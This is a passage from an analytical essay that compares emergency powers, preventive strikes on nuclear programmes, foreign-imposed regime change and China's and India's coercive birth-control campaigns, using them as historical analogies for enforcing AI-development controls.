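Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied the problem through constitutional design. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which differ in how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gets. Their *Emergencies* (2022) examines what happened after natural disasters. This helps with the difficulty in Lührmann and Rooney's study, since a government can't cause an earthquake as a pretext, and researchers can account for each disaster's severity.

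Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. The result surprised them, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that some governments use a disaster to strengthen their own position instead of dealing with it. They also found that basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

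The first finding is more striking but also more doubtful, because countries don't receive their constitutions at random. A country with a history of strong presidents may also have worse building standards and hospitals. The finding about rights is easier to believe because the mechanism is direct. Neither finding supports the idea that wide powers are worth the harm they do because they make the rescue more effective.

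### Who decides that the danger has passed

Historical cases show how emergency powers end in more detail than the statistics do, and India is an awkward one. In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, which threatened her seat. Within two weeks the president declared an emergency on her advice. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press, and her party's majority in parliament approved the emergency and postponed elections. In January 1977 she called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost badly.

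| Case | Who granted the power | Who could end it | Could the holder extend it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman dictators | A consul, usually at the Senate's request | It lapsed with the task or after six months | No | They left office |
| Sulla, 82 BC | A law passed under his army's eye | Sulla | He had no limit to extend | He resigned after mass killings |
| Caesar, 49–44 BC | Laws and votes he controlled | Caesar | Yes, in practice | He kept power until his murder |
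| Ebert, 1919–25 | Himself, as president | The Reichstag | Yes, by new decree | Parliament resumed its work |
| Hindenburg, 1930–33 | Himself, as president | The Reichstag, unless he dissolved it | Yes | Decrees displaced laws, then Hitler took over |
| Indira Gandhi, 1975–77 | The president, on her advice | Her cabinet, or a parliament she controlled | Yes | She called an election and lost |

The early Roman dictators are the only rulers in the table who routinely left office, and the only ones who needed someone else both to start the emergency and to prolong it. When the ruler controlled both decisions, the result depended on the ruler's character and calculation. Ebert wanted parliament back, Sulla had finished what he came to do, and Gandhi called an election she wrongly expected to win. Caesar and Hindenburg did not intend to give up their powers. A country that relies on the ruler's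 choice may get one who steps down, but it can't know that beforehand.

Time limits on emergency powers helped little when the holder could get them renewed. The Enabling Act had a time limit, and the Committee of Public Safety in France needed its mandate renewed every month, but the deputies were afraid to refuse. A body with the right to end an emergency also needs to be able to meet, and to survive trying to end it. India's parliament acted on this lesson after 1977 by amending the constitution. An emergency now needs approval by special majorities in both houses within a month and again every six months, and a simple majority of the lower house can end it.

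It also mattered how precisely the grant of power defined the task. When a Roman dictator was appointed to fight a war or hold an election, anyone could see whether the war was over or the election had taken place. Sulla's commission to put the state to rights had no such end point. Neither did the German decree of February 1933, which was officially a defence against Communist violence, because the government that benefited from it was the only judge of whether that danger persisted.

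The failure condition here is that an actor decides for itself when its emergency ends. The evidence for this condition is moderate. The Roman and German cases support it, as does the finding that juntas held elections sooner when foreign donors could punish delay. But the cases are few, the statistical studies did not separate the power to end an emergency from other features of a constitution, and severe crises could explain part of the pattern. The condition also overlaps with the one supported by the revolutions, that no one outside the ruling group could lawfully dismiss it, so the two should not be treated as fully separate findings.

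## Preventive strikes and governments imposed from outside

Voters, a parliament or rival officers may still find a way to end emergency rule. When one state bombs another or replaces its government, the people affected have no such way to stop it. A country outside an AI treaty would be in that position if its members struck the country's data centres, and so would every rival of a government that policed AI development worldwide.

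A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a threat that is not yet imminent. The usual argument for one is that a growing power may sincerely promise to leave its neighbours alone, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. A state that expects to fall behind may therefore prefer to fight now. German generals reasoned this way in 1914, when they expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917. Historians still disagree about how much this reasoning helped to cause the First World War.

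People who debate whether preventive strikes work often treat three separate questions as one: how long the strike delayed the threat, whether it left the target more determined, and what kind of government the target had afterwards. A strike can succeed on one of these and fail badly on another.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel's government said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. All the aircraft returned safely, and for years Osirak was the standard example of a preventive strike that worked.

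Much better evidence about Iraq's side of the story emerged after the American-led invasion of 2003. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources on the nuclear programme and found that the attack closed off the reactor route and forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult one. But the attack also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed before. Although that programme was grossly inefficient, it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

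Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq intended Osirak to train its scientists, not to produce plutonium for weapons. They would need the skills they learned there if Iraq later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not monitor. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to increasing the scientists and money at the site tenfold. That essay uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for an operation that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

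Defenders of the raid can reasonably reply that Saddam had invaded Iran the year before, and that a ruler like that might have decided to build a bomb anyway, with a working reactor and trained staff to help him. If he had possessed one in 1990, driving his army out of Kuwait would have been far more dangerous. But the Iraqi programme stopped because he invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and then faced intrusive inspections, none of which Israel could have counted on in 1981.

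### Striking early or striking late

In September 2007, Israel also bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria never rebuilt it. Seven years later the jihadist group Islamic State controlled much of the surrounding province, so the strike may have prevented the group from capturing nuclear material, which could have been worse than a Syrian bomb.

The Belfer brief suggests why the two countries might respond differently. A state with only the beginnings of a programme loses most of it in an attack, may struggle to find another foreign supplier, and may decide that starting again isn't worth it. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly. It also has scientists and officials whose careers depend on the programme, and the attack has given it a reason to want a deterrent. States in between could respond either way. The brief offers this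 as a plausible hypothesis, and the handful of cases can't support much more than that.

Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, many of them during wars, fit the general pattern. The peacetime raids delayed the targeted programmes only modestly, and the wartime raids had less effect, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important equipment was.

A preventive strike is most likely to work early, when there is little evidence that the target is building a weapon. By the time the evidence is good, the target may be able to recover from the attack.

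States seem to decide whether to strike mainly on what they believe about the other side. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Rendall and colleagues expect beliefs to matter in the same way with AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over research that looks harmless, but much easier to imagine an attack if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

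### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was among the more advanced. Iran had enriched uranium until 60% of it was the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, a short step from the roughly 90% used in bombs. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran's stockpile of this material had grown. According to PBS's *Strike on Iran*, the agency had not found evidence of a systematic weapons programme. The Israeli research institute INSS (2025) judged that Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, had refrained from ordering a bomb, apparently because he feared it would bring war with Israel and the United States.

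Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Officials immediately disagreed about how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program (Croucher 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). The table also takes the Israeli estimate from CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and the American intelligence agencies' estimates from Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* and a Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco.

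| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked report | June 2025 | Set back by a few months |
| President Trump | June 2025 | Set back by decades |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Set back by many years |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | Set back by one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025 | Time needed for a bomb up from 3–6 months to about 9–12 |
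| US intelligence agencies | May 2026 | No further change |

The intelligence agencies' figures imply that the strikes gained roughly six months. But David Albright, who has studied the Iranian programme for decades, called the campaign "very successful" from a technical point of view in Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026). His organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, reviewed the damage five months after the first strikes. Its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* concluded that Iran could no longer produce significant quantities of enriched uranium or of the centrifuges used to enrich it.

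Both views could be right, since the strikes may have ruined an industry that took decades to build while leaving more than 400 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 60%. Enriching that material to weapons grade would take a far smaller plant than the ones Iran lost. Experts think it might be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. They mainly attacked conventional military targets, though Israel hit several nuclear sites. After two months, Slattery and colleagues found the American estimate unchanged.

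Nobody outside Iran can now check where the uranium is. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). As a result of the strikes, the attacking governments lost much of the information they would need to judge whether the bombing had worked.

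Iran also seems to be moving what is left of its nuclear programme out of reach. Norman, Peled and Ward (2026) report in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* that Israeli intelligence concluded Iran had transferred thousands of centrifuges to tunnels under the mountain. Croucher reports that the halls there lie at least 100 metres down, while America's heaviest bunker-busting bomb penetrates about 60 metres. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Rodgers and Comstock describe heavy new activity at the site since January 2026, but analysts at their institute could neither confirm nor refute that the centrifuges are there.

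The effect on Iran's intentions is harder to establish. INSS thought in December 2025 that the war had made Iran want nuclear weapons more but had also made its leaders afraid of provoking another attack. The 2026 war then brought Khamenei's son Mojtaba to power. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reports that American intelligence considers him far keener on a bomb than his father. Much of the evidence about his views dates from before that war. If that evidence is accurate, the war may have affected Iran's intentions more by changing its leader than by changing anyone's mind. In November 2026, Iranians were openly debating a new nuclear doctrine and withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

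There is no public evidence that Iran has built a weapon. In a July 2026 policy brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that American threats have so far kept Iran from recovering its buried uranium. If so, the delay lasts only as long as the attacker is ready to bomb again. Croucher cites analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who consider bombing Iran every few months unsustainable. An AI treaty enforced by strikes, or deterrence by sabotage, could require the same repeated effort.

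### What happens after a foreign power changes the government

A bombed regime can decide to rebuild, so an attacker who wants a permanent solution may decide to replace the regime. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power removed a country's ruler or government, and asked whether the country became more democratic. They tried to correct for how interveners choose their targets, since a country that attracts an invasion is likely to differ from its neighbours already. They also separated cases in which the intervener only replaced the leader from those in which it tried to build democratic institutions.

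On average, intervention did not make the target country more democratic. Replacing leaders did little good, and sponsoring elections and writing constitutions was not enough either. Institution-building worked mainly in countries that were already fairly rich, had no deep ethnic or religious divisions, and had earlier experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan after 1945, the famous successes, both had industrial economies and had held competitive elections within living memory.

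These preconditions are features of the target country, so an intervener can't create them through more effort. Afghanistan had none of them in 2001. The United States and its allies stayed for twenty years and spent enormous sums, but the government they supported collapsed in August 2021, before the last American troops left. Even the successes in the study may not be due to intervention, since a country that meets all the conditions might have become democratic after losing its dictator in some other way.

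An intervener may not care about democracy and may want only a government that stops doing something dangerous. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke tested whether installing a new government makes later armed disputes between the intervener and the target state less likely, using both open interventions and covert American ones from the Cold War. They found that on average it did not, and that in some circumstances it made disputes more likely. They attribute this to the position of the new ruler, who owes the job to foreigners but has to survive among his own people. He risks a revolt at home if he does what his patron wants and a quarrel with the patron if he doesn't.

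Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power in Congo in 1997, partly so that he would suppress hostile militias near their borders. Their soldiers' presence made him look like a puppet, and in 1998 he ordered foreign troops out. Rwanda and Uganda invaded again within days. The war drew in several other countries and killed an enormous number of people, mostly through disease and hunger.

### Iraq, 2003

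American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included an informant who had made up his story and aluminium tubes that turned out to be for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. The nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

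The mistake was partly a late consequence of the attack on Osirak. Iraq hid its programme after 1981, so the inspectors who arrived in 1991 found far more than anyone had expected. Analysts who had underestimated Saddam were determined not to do it again, and they took the absence of evidence as a sign of concealment. The Belfer brief warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and make outsiders falsely confident, and both happened in Iraq before the false alarm.

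The United States and its allies had time to check whether Iraq had banned weapons programmes before they invaded. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and the IAEA reported in early March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began about two weeks later. A defender of the invasion could say that Saddam had cheated inspectors before and let them in this time only because an army was assembling on his border. The claim about the army is probably true, and it suggests that the threat of force had made the inspections possible before the invasion ended them.

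The army and government fell within three weeks. In May the American occupation authority banned senior members of the ruling Baath party from public employment, which put tens of thousands of people out of work, and then dissolved the armed forces. Several hundred thousand men with military training lost their pay and status, and the country lost the one organisation that might have kept order. Some of them joined the insurgency, and a number of former officers later held senior posts in Islamic State.

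Iraq Body Count, which compiles media and official reports, has recorded about 200,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion. Saddam's government had also killed huge numbers of people, including at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988, but it was killing far fewer by 2003. Iraqis have since changed their government several times through elections and bargaining in parliament, which they could not do under Saddam. Still, it is hard to argue that the invasion made Iraqis safer over the following decade, and the threat used to justify it did not exist.

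### Uganda and Cambodia, 1979

In 1979 two poor countries, Vietnam and Tanzania, overthrew the murderous governments of neighbouring Cambodia and Uganda without anyone's authorisation. Both had been attacked first, and both justified their actions mainly as self-defence. They belong in the comparison because they went much further than defending a border and because they stopped those governments' mass killings.

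The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in 1975 and caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million people, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population, through execution, starvation and forced labour. They also raided Vietnamese villages and killed thousands of civilians. Vietnam invaded in late December 1978 and took the capital, Phnom Penh, two weeks later. The mass killing ended almost at once wherever Vietnamese troops took control. Few if any other uses of force since 1945 have saved so many people so quickly.

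Vietnam installed a government of Cambodian communists, many of them defectors from the Khmer Rouge, and kept an army there for ten years to protect it. China invaded northern Vietnam in retaliation. The Khmer Rouge fought on from the Thai border with Chinese arms. They, and later a coalition that included them, held Cambodia's seat at the United Nations throughout the 1980s. The UN organised an election in 1993, but Hun Sen, prime minister under the Vietnamese since 1985, refused to accept defeat and forced his way into a coalition. He removed his main partner in a coup in 1997 and handed the premiership to his son in 2023. Cambodia's regime has been repressive and very hard to remove, but it has still been far better than the Khmer Rouge regime it replaced.

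Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, had killed an estimated 100,000 to 500,000 people when he invaded a strip of northern Tanzania in October 1978. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, drove him out, decided to continue into Uganda, and captured Kampala with the help of Ugandan exiles in April 1979. The exiles had little in common except opposition to Amin. Uganda had two presidents in thirteen months, then a military commission, then a disputed election in December 1980 that returned Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown, to power. A civil war followed, and estimates of the number killed are about as high as those for Amin's whole rule. Yoweri Museveni won the war in January 1986 and was still president forty years later.

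Tanzania could not afford a long occupation of Uganda and withdrew most of its troops by 1981. Vietnam stayed in Cambodia, spent heavily and lost many lives, and left behind a government that could control its territory. The contrast suggests that whether killing resumed depended a good deal on whether anyone could govern after the victory, though Obote's return and Uganda's divided army would have caused trouble in any case.

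Refugees had described the killing in both countries for years, so neither intervention depended on a forecast, and the attackers could see whether the killing had stopped. Someone who strikes to prevent a future catastrophe has neither advantage. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how badly a judgement about a future threat can go wrong. Nobody can yet say for certain what Iraq would have done with the Osirak reactor if Israel had not bombed it in 1981.

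### The preventive war that Bertrand Russell recommended

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that it should use those years to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy, as a step towards a world government with a monopoly on major weapons. He believed that a world with several nuclear-armed powers would eventually destroy itself, so he wanted the West to threaten war if Stalin refused. Russell thought Stalin would probably give in. If Stalin did not, Russell preferred to fight before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and in a 1948 letter he accepted that western Europe might be overrun and devastated. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, adding that a threat is useless unless one is prepared to carry it out.

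Russell's argument has nearly the same structure as the case for a pivotal act, with the American nuclear monopoly in place of the leading laboratory's head start. He probably overestimated what that monopoly could achieve. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and could leave the Red Army free to occupy western Europe. Even if the United States had won, it would then have had to keep a vast and hostile country from building a bomb for as long as anyone knew how to make one.

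In June 1946 the American government made an offer without an ultimatum. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. States that cheated would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before the controls began, and insisted on keeping its veto, so each side was asking the other to take the risk. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused any terms. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

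Later arrangements were more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty let five states keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

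In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that people who expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually be used built a coalition for nonproliferation rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines. The Americans and Soviets cooperated in it despite hating each other. This is broadly right, though it leaves out some of the coercion. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon weapons programmes by making clear that they could lose its protection, and Israel has never relied on the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone. The system has also failed to stop several determined states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

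Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American warships were harassing reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that a warning of incoming American missiles was a malfunction. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is nearly certain to fail eventually.

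The long peace is only weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 would have been about 46%. At 5% a year, it would have been about 2%. The record is good evidence against the highest estimates of the danger but almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 1%, which would still make a war more likely than not over a century. Russell was wrong that the only alternatives were a showdown or early ruin. He may still prove right that many nuclear powers cannot coexist for ever, but the war he was willing to fight would certainly have killed millions of people and might not have removed the danger.

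Moderate evidence suggests that preventive strikes fail when the target keeps the knowledge and the motive to rebuild. Iraq rebuilt in secret, and Iran has kept its expertise and probably much of its uranium, while Syria, whose project depended on foreign help, did not try again. However, there are few cases, and Iran's is unfinished. The evidence on strikes concerns whether the danger returns, and only indirectly how the target's rulers treat their people. Moderate evidence also suggests that imposing a government fails when the intervener can neither govern the country afterwards nor leave behind someone who can. This pattern holds across 70 cases and in the histories of Iraq and Uganda, but many of the countries were poor and divided and would have been hard for anyone to govern.

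## Coercive programmes built on forecasts of disaster

In the 1970s and 1980s, the governments of China and India used force on millions of their own citizens because experts had forecast that population growth would keep their countries poor and hungry. These programmes are the nearest historical parallel to permanent controls on computing, which would also be based on experts' forecasts and restrict people who had done nothing wrong.

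A coercive programme built on a forecast of disaster can be wrong about the danger, the remedy, or both. A government may exaggerate a threat but respond sensibly, or judge the threat correctly but choose a response that hurts people for little benefit.

### Song Jian's projection

In 1978 China had about 960 million people. Its new leaders, Deng Xiaoping and his allies, wanted national income to reach $1,000 a head by 2000, and every additional person lowered the average. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has studied the one-child policy for decades, traces it to the advice of Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. He was also a protégé of Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

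Song travelled to Europe in the late 1970s, when some mathematicians there were treating population as an engineering problem. Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* describes a possible inspiration, a paper co-written by the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder on how to adjust the birth rate to "steer" a population towards a chosen age profile as quickly as possible. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that Song also boldly and arbitrarily adapted the work of the Club of Rome, the international group that sponsored *The Limits to Growth* (1972). That book's computer model showed population and industry growing until resources ran short and both collapsed. An online essay, *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, disputes Song's connection to the Club of Rome on the grounds that Greenhalgh could show only that he had cited a different book,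 *Blueprint for Survival*, which used no world model.

Song's basic method was standard. A demographer takes the number of people at each age, uses death rates to estimate how many will survive the year, uses birth rates to add the new babies, and repeats the calculation for each later year. Over a long period, the projected population depends mostly on the fertility rate, which is the number of children the average woman would have in her lifetime at current rates. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) explains that in one widely used scenario, Song's group set this rate at three and kept it there for a hundred years. At that rate, each generation is nearly 40% larger than the one before, and China's population would reach 4.3 billion by 2080.

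The fertility rate of three came from a 1975 survey. Better data later put the rate for that year at about 3.6, a difference that would roughly double the projected population over a century, though Song wrote in a footnote that it had no effect on the projection. His more serious mistake was to treat a constant rate as a forecast. Chinese fertility had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to below three by 1979, and there was little reason to expect the fall to stop. Yi Fuxian, a longtime opponent of the policy, wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that without any official limits the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion.

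Song's group also calculated that the best population for China in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that reaching it would require a fertility rate close to one child per woman.

Few people in China could check this work. Mao's government had shut down demography in the 1950s, while defence scientists had kept their jobs and equipment. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial Communist Party school, objected at a 1979 conference in Chengdu, where he raised the problem of an ageing population and proposed a limit of two children. Nobody there spoke for or against the idea, according to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a century of population figures within an hour, when hardly anyone had a computer. Greenhalgh objects in a companion Marketplace piece (2010) that Song had no reliable data for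 these calculations. She adds that many rural families found having only one child unthinkable, a point Liang had argued without success in key meetings.

It is less clear how much the forecast caused the policy. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) argues that the core ideas came from Western science and that Song persuaded the leaders that his solution was the only way out. But *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) points out that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's projections reached them. On that view, the model mainly gave them a scientific-sounding reason for a policy they already wanted. The records that might settle this are not public. Both accounts suggest that politicians have little incentive to check a forecast that supports their plans.

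### Enforcement and its results

The party leadership explained the policy to its members in an open letter in September 1980, warning that the population could otherwise reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century. *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016) describes how officials enforced it. Couples needed a state permit to have a child. Women had regular gynaecological examinations, and officials pressed anyone with an unauthorised pregnancy to have an abortion immediately. City dwellers who disobeyed could lose their jobs. In the countryside, where parents depended on a son to support them in old age, officials sometimes forced women onto trucks and took them to be sterilised. Some villagers fled until the baby was born, some bribed or attacked officials, and some killed newborn girls.

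In late 1982 the government responded to this resistance with a harsher campaign. Its aim, according to Greenhalgh in The China Project's *‘One of the most troubling social policies of modern times’* (2023), was to sterilise one partner in every couple with two or more children and abort all unauthorised pregnancies. In 1983 doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. White notes that local officials, under heavy pressure to meet their targets, sterilised many women who had long since finished having children and were already using contraception.

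Even so, Whyte (2015) observes in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* that fertility was higher in 1990 than in 1980. The government was partly responsible. Its 1970s campaign, called "later, longer, fewer", had made couples marry late, wait several years between births and stop at two or three children. The new campaign focused on the number of births and neglected late marriage, while a revised marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at marriage fell by about two years, so many more couples started families at the same time.

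Whyte, Wang and Cai calculate that at least 70% of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy, which suggests that this much harsher policy added little to what the milder campaign before it had achieved. The earlier campaign was also coercive, and they consider compulsion the main reason it worked, so the figure doesn't show that coercion fails to reduce births.

Chinese officials have nevertheless said that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The figure originated in a study that the birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the difference between projected and actual births as 338 million births prevented. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, crediting the entire reduction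 to the one-child policy. The study's projection implied that without birth limits, China would have had 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. By then, the average had fallen to 22 in sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits.

The demographer Daniel Goodkind thinks the official figure may be about right. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), he projected China's population if its fertility had followed the path of Vietnam or of the same sixteen countries. He concluded that all the restrictions since the early 1970s had together reduced the 2015 population by 360 to 520 million, and that the one-child phase could account for 400 million of this. Wang and colleagues reran the calculation and found that the 400 million figure required fertility to jump from 2.8 to 4.6 in a single year if the one-child policy had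 not begun. Goodkind replied that he had assumed a jump to 4.0, because China had lowered the marriage age and parents would have made up for births they had missed (Hvistendahl 2017, *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*).

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to choose the comparison less subjectively. They built a "synthetic China", a weighted average of other countries that matched China's fertility, life expectancy and similar features before each policy began. Any later difference between China and this average would show the policy's effect.

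| Who made the estimate | Policy | Reduction in births or population |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-planning commission's study | All limits, 1970–1998 | 338 million births |
| Goodkind | All limits, to 2015 | 360–520 million people |
| Goodkind | One-child phase, to 2015 | 400 million people |
| Wang and colleagues, rerunning Goodkind with a smaller rebound | One-child phase, to 2015 | 130–239 million people |
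| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | "Later, longer, fewer", by the end of the 1970s | 85 million people |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | One-child policy, to 2015 | No statistically clear effect |

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the one-child policy. According to *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, Gietel-Basten and colleagues switched to a new comparison in 1979, and so never explained the large gap that remained between China and the countries it had resembled in 1970. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure the effect of everything China did. But judging the one-child policy as a remedy means comparing it with the milder programme already in place, and by that comparison the benefit looks small. It may not have been zero, since South Korea made up three-quarters of the synthetic China used for comparison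 after 1979 and was growing rich unusually fast. Greenhalgh told Hvistendahl that nobody can statistically separate the effects of the policy from those of social change.

China's one-child policy was based on mistakes about both the danger and the remedy. In 1985 Greenhalgh and John Bongaarts showed that a two-child limit with later marriage and wide spacing between births could have met the government's target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. Under the one-child policy, the 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion.

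### Why it lasted 35 years

The party had presented the policy as an emergency measure that would last about 30 years, but the government could have discovered its mistake much sooner. In the mid-1980s it let Liang try a two-child limit in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province. Fertility there fell more smoothly than in the rest of the country, without the sharp rise in the proportion of boys seen elsewhere. The trial made no difference to national policy for decades.

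The birth-planning commission existed to control births, so it had little reason to welcome evidence that fertility had fallen. When the 2000 census showed fertility well below two children per woman, the commission rejected the result and insisted that births could rebound. China's statistics bureau eventually published its own lower estimate. Local officials had a reason to hide births, because from about 1991 they could lose a promotion or their job for missing a birth target, however well they did at everything else. In 2004, a group that included almost all the leading Chinese demographers proposed a way to end the one-child policy. The government announced the end of the policy in October 2015.

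China now has the opposite problem. *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (Yi, 2026) reports that the country recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, little more than half the number projected when the policy ended. The Bush Center's *The middling kingdom* reports that the United Nations expects the population to fall to 633 million by 2100. That is below the ceiling Song's group considered ideal for 2080, and the government is trying to raise the birth rate to avoid such a decline.

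### India's Emergency

Experts also feared famine in India, and they had better reason to than Song had for his forecast of four billion people. Drought had brought Bihar close to famine in 1966 and 1967. In his bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opens in Delhi, the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people worldwide would starve in the 1970s. New varieties of wheat and rice were already raising Indian harvests, and the mass starvation he predicted did not happen.

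Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, from 1975 to 1977, let officials use methods that voters would not have accepted. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. In April 1976 the central government made part of its aid to each state depend on the state's family planning results. The states gave quotas to district officials, who passed them on to policemen and schoolteachers. A teacher who failed to bring in enough people could lose pay, and a poor family might need a sterilisation certificate to get a plot of land or a licence. Police in some northern towns and villages rounded up men to be sterilised.

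The target for the year to March 1977 was 4.3 million sterilisations. Officials reported about 8.3 million, roughly three-quarters of them vasectomies, which was three times as many sterilisations as the year before. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

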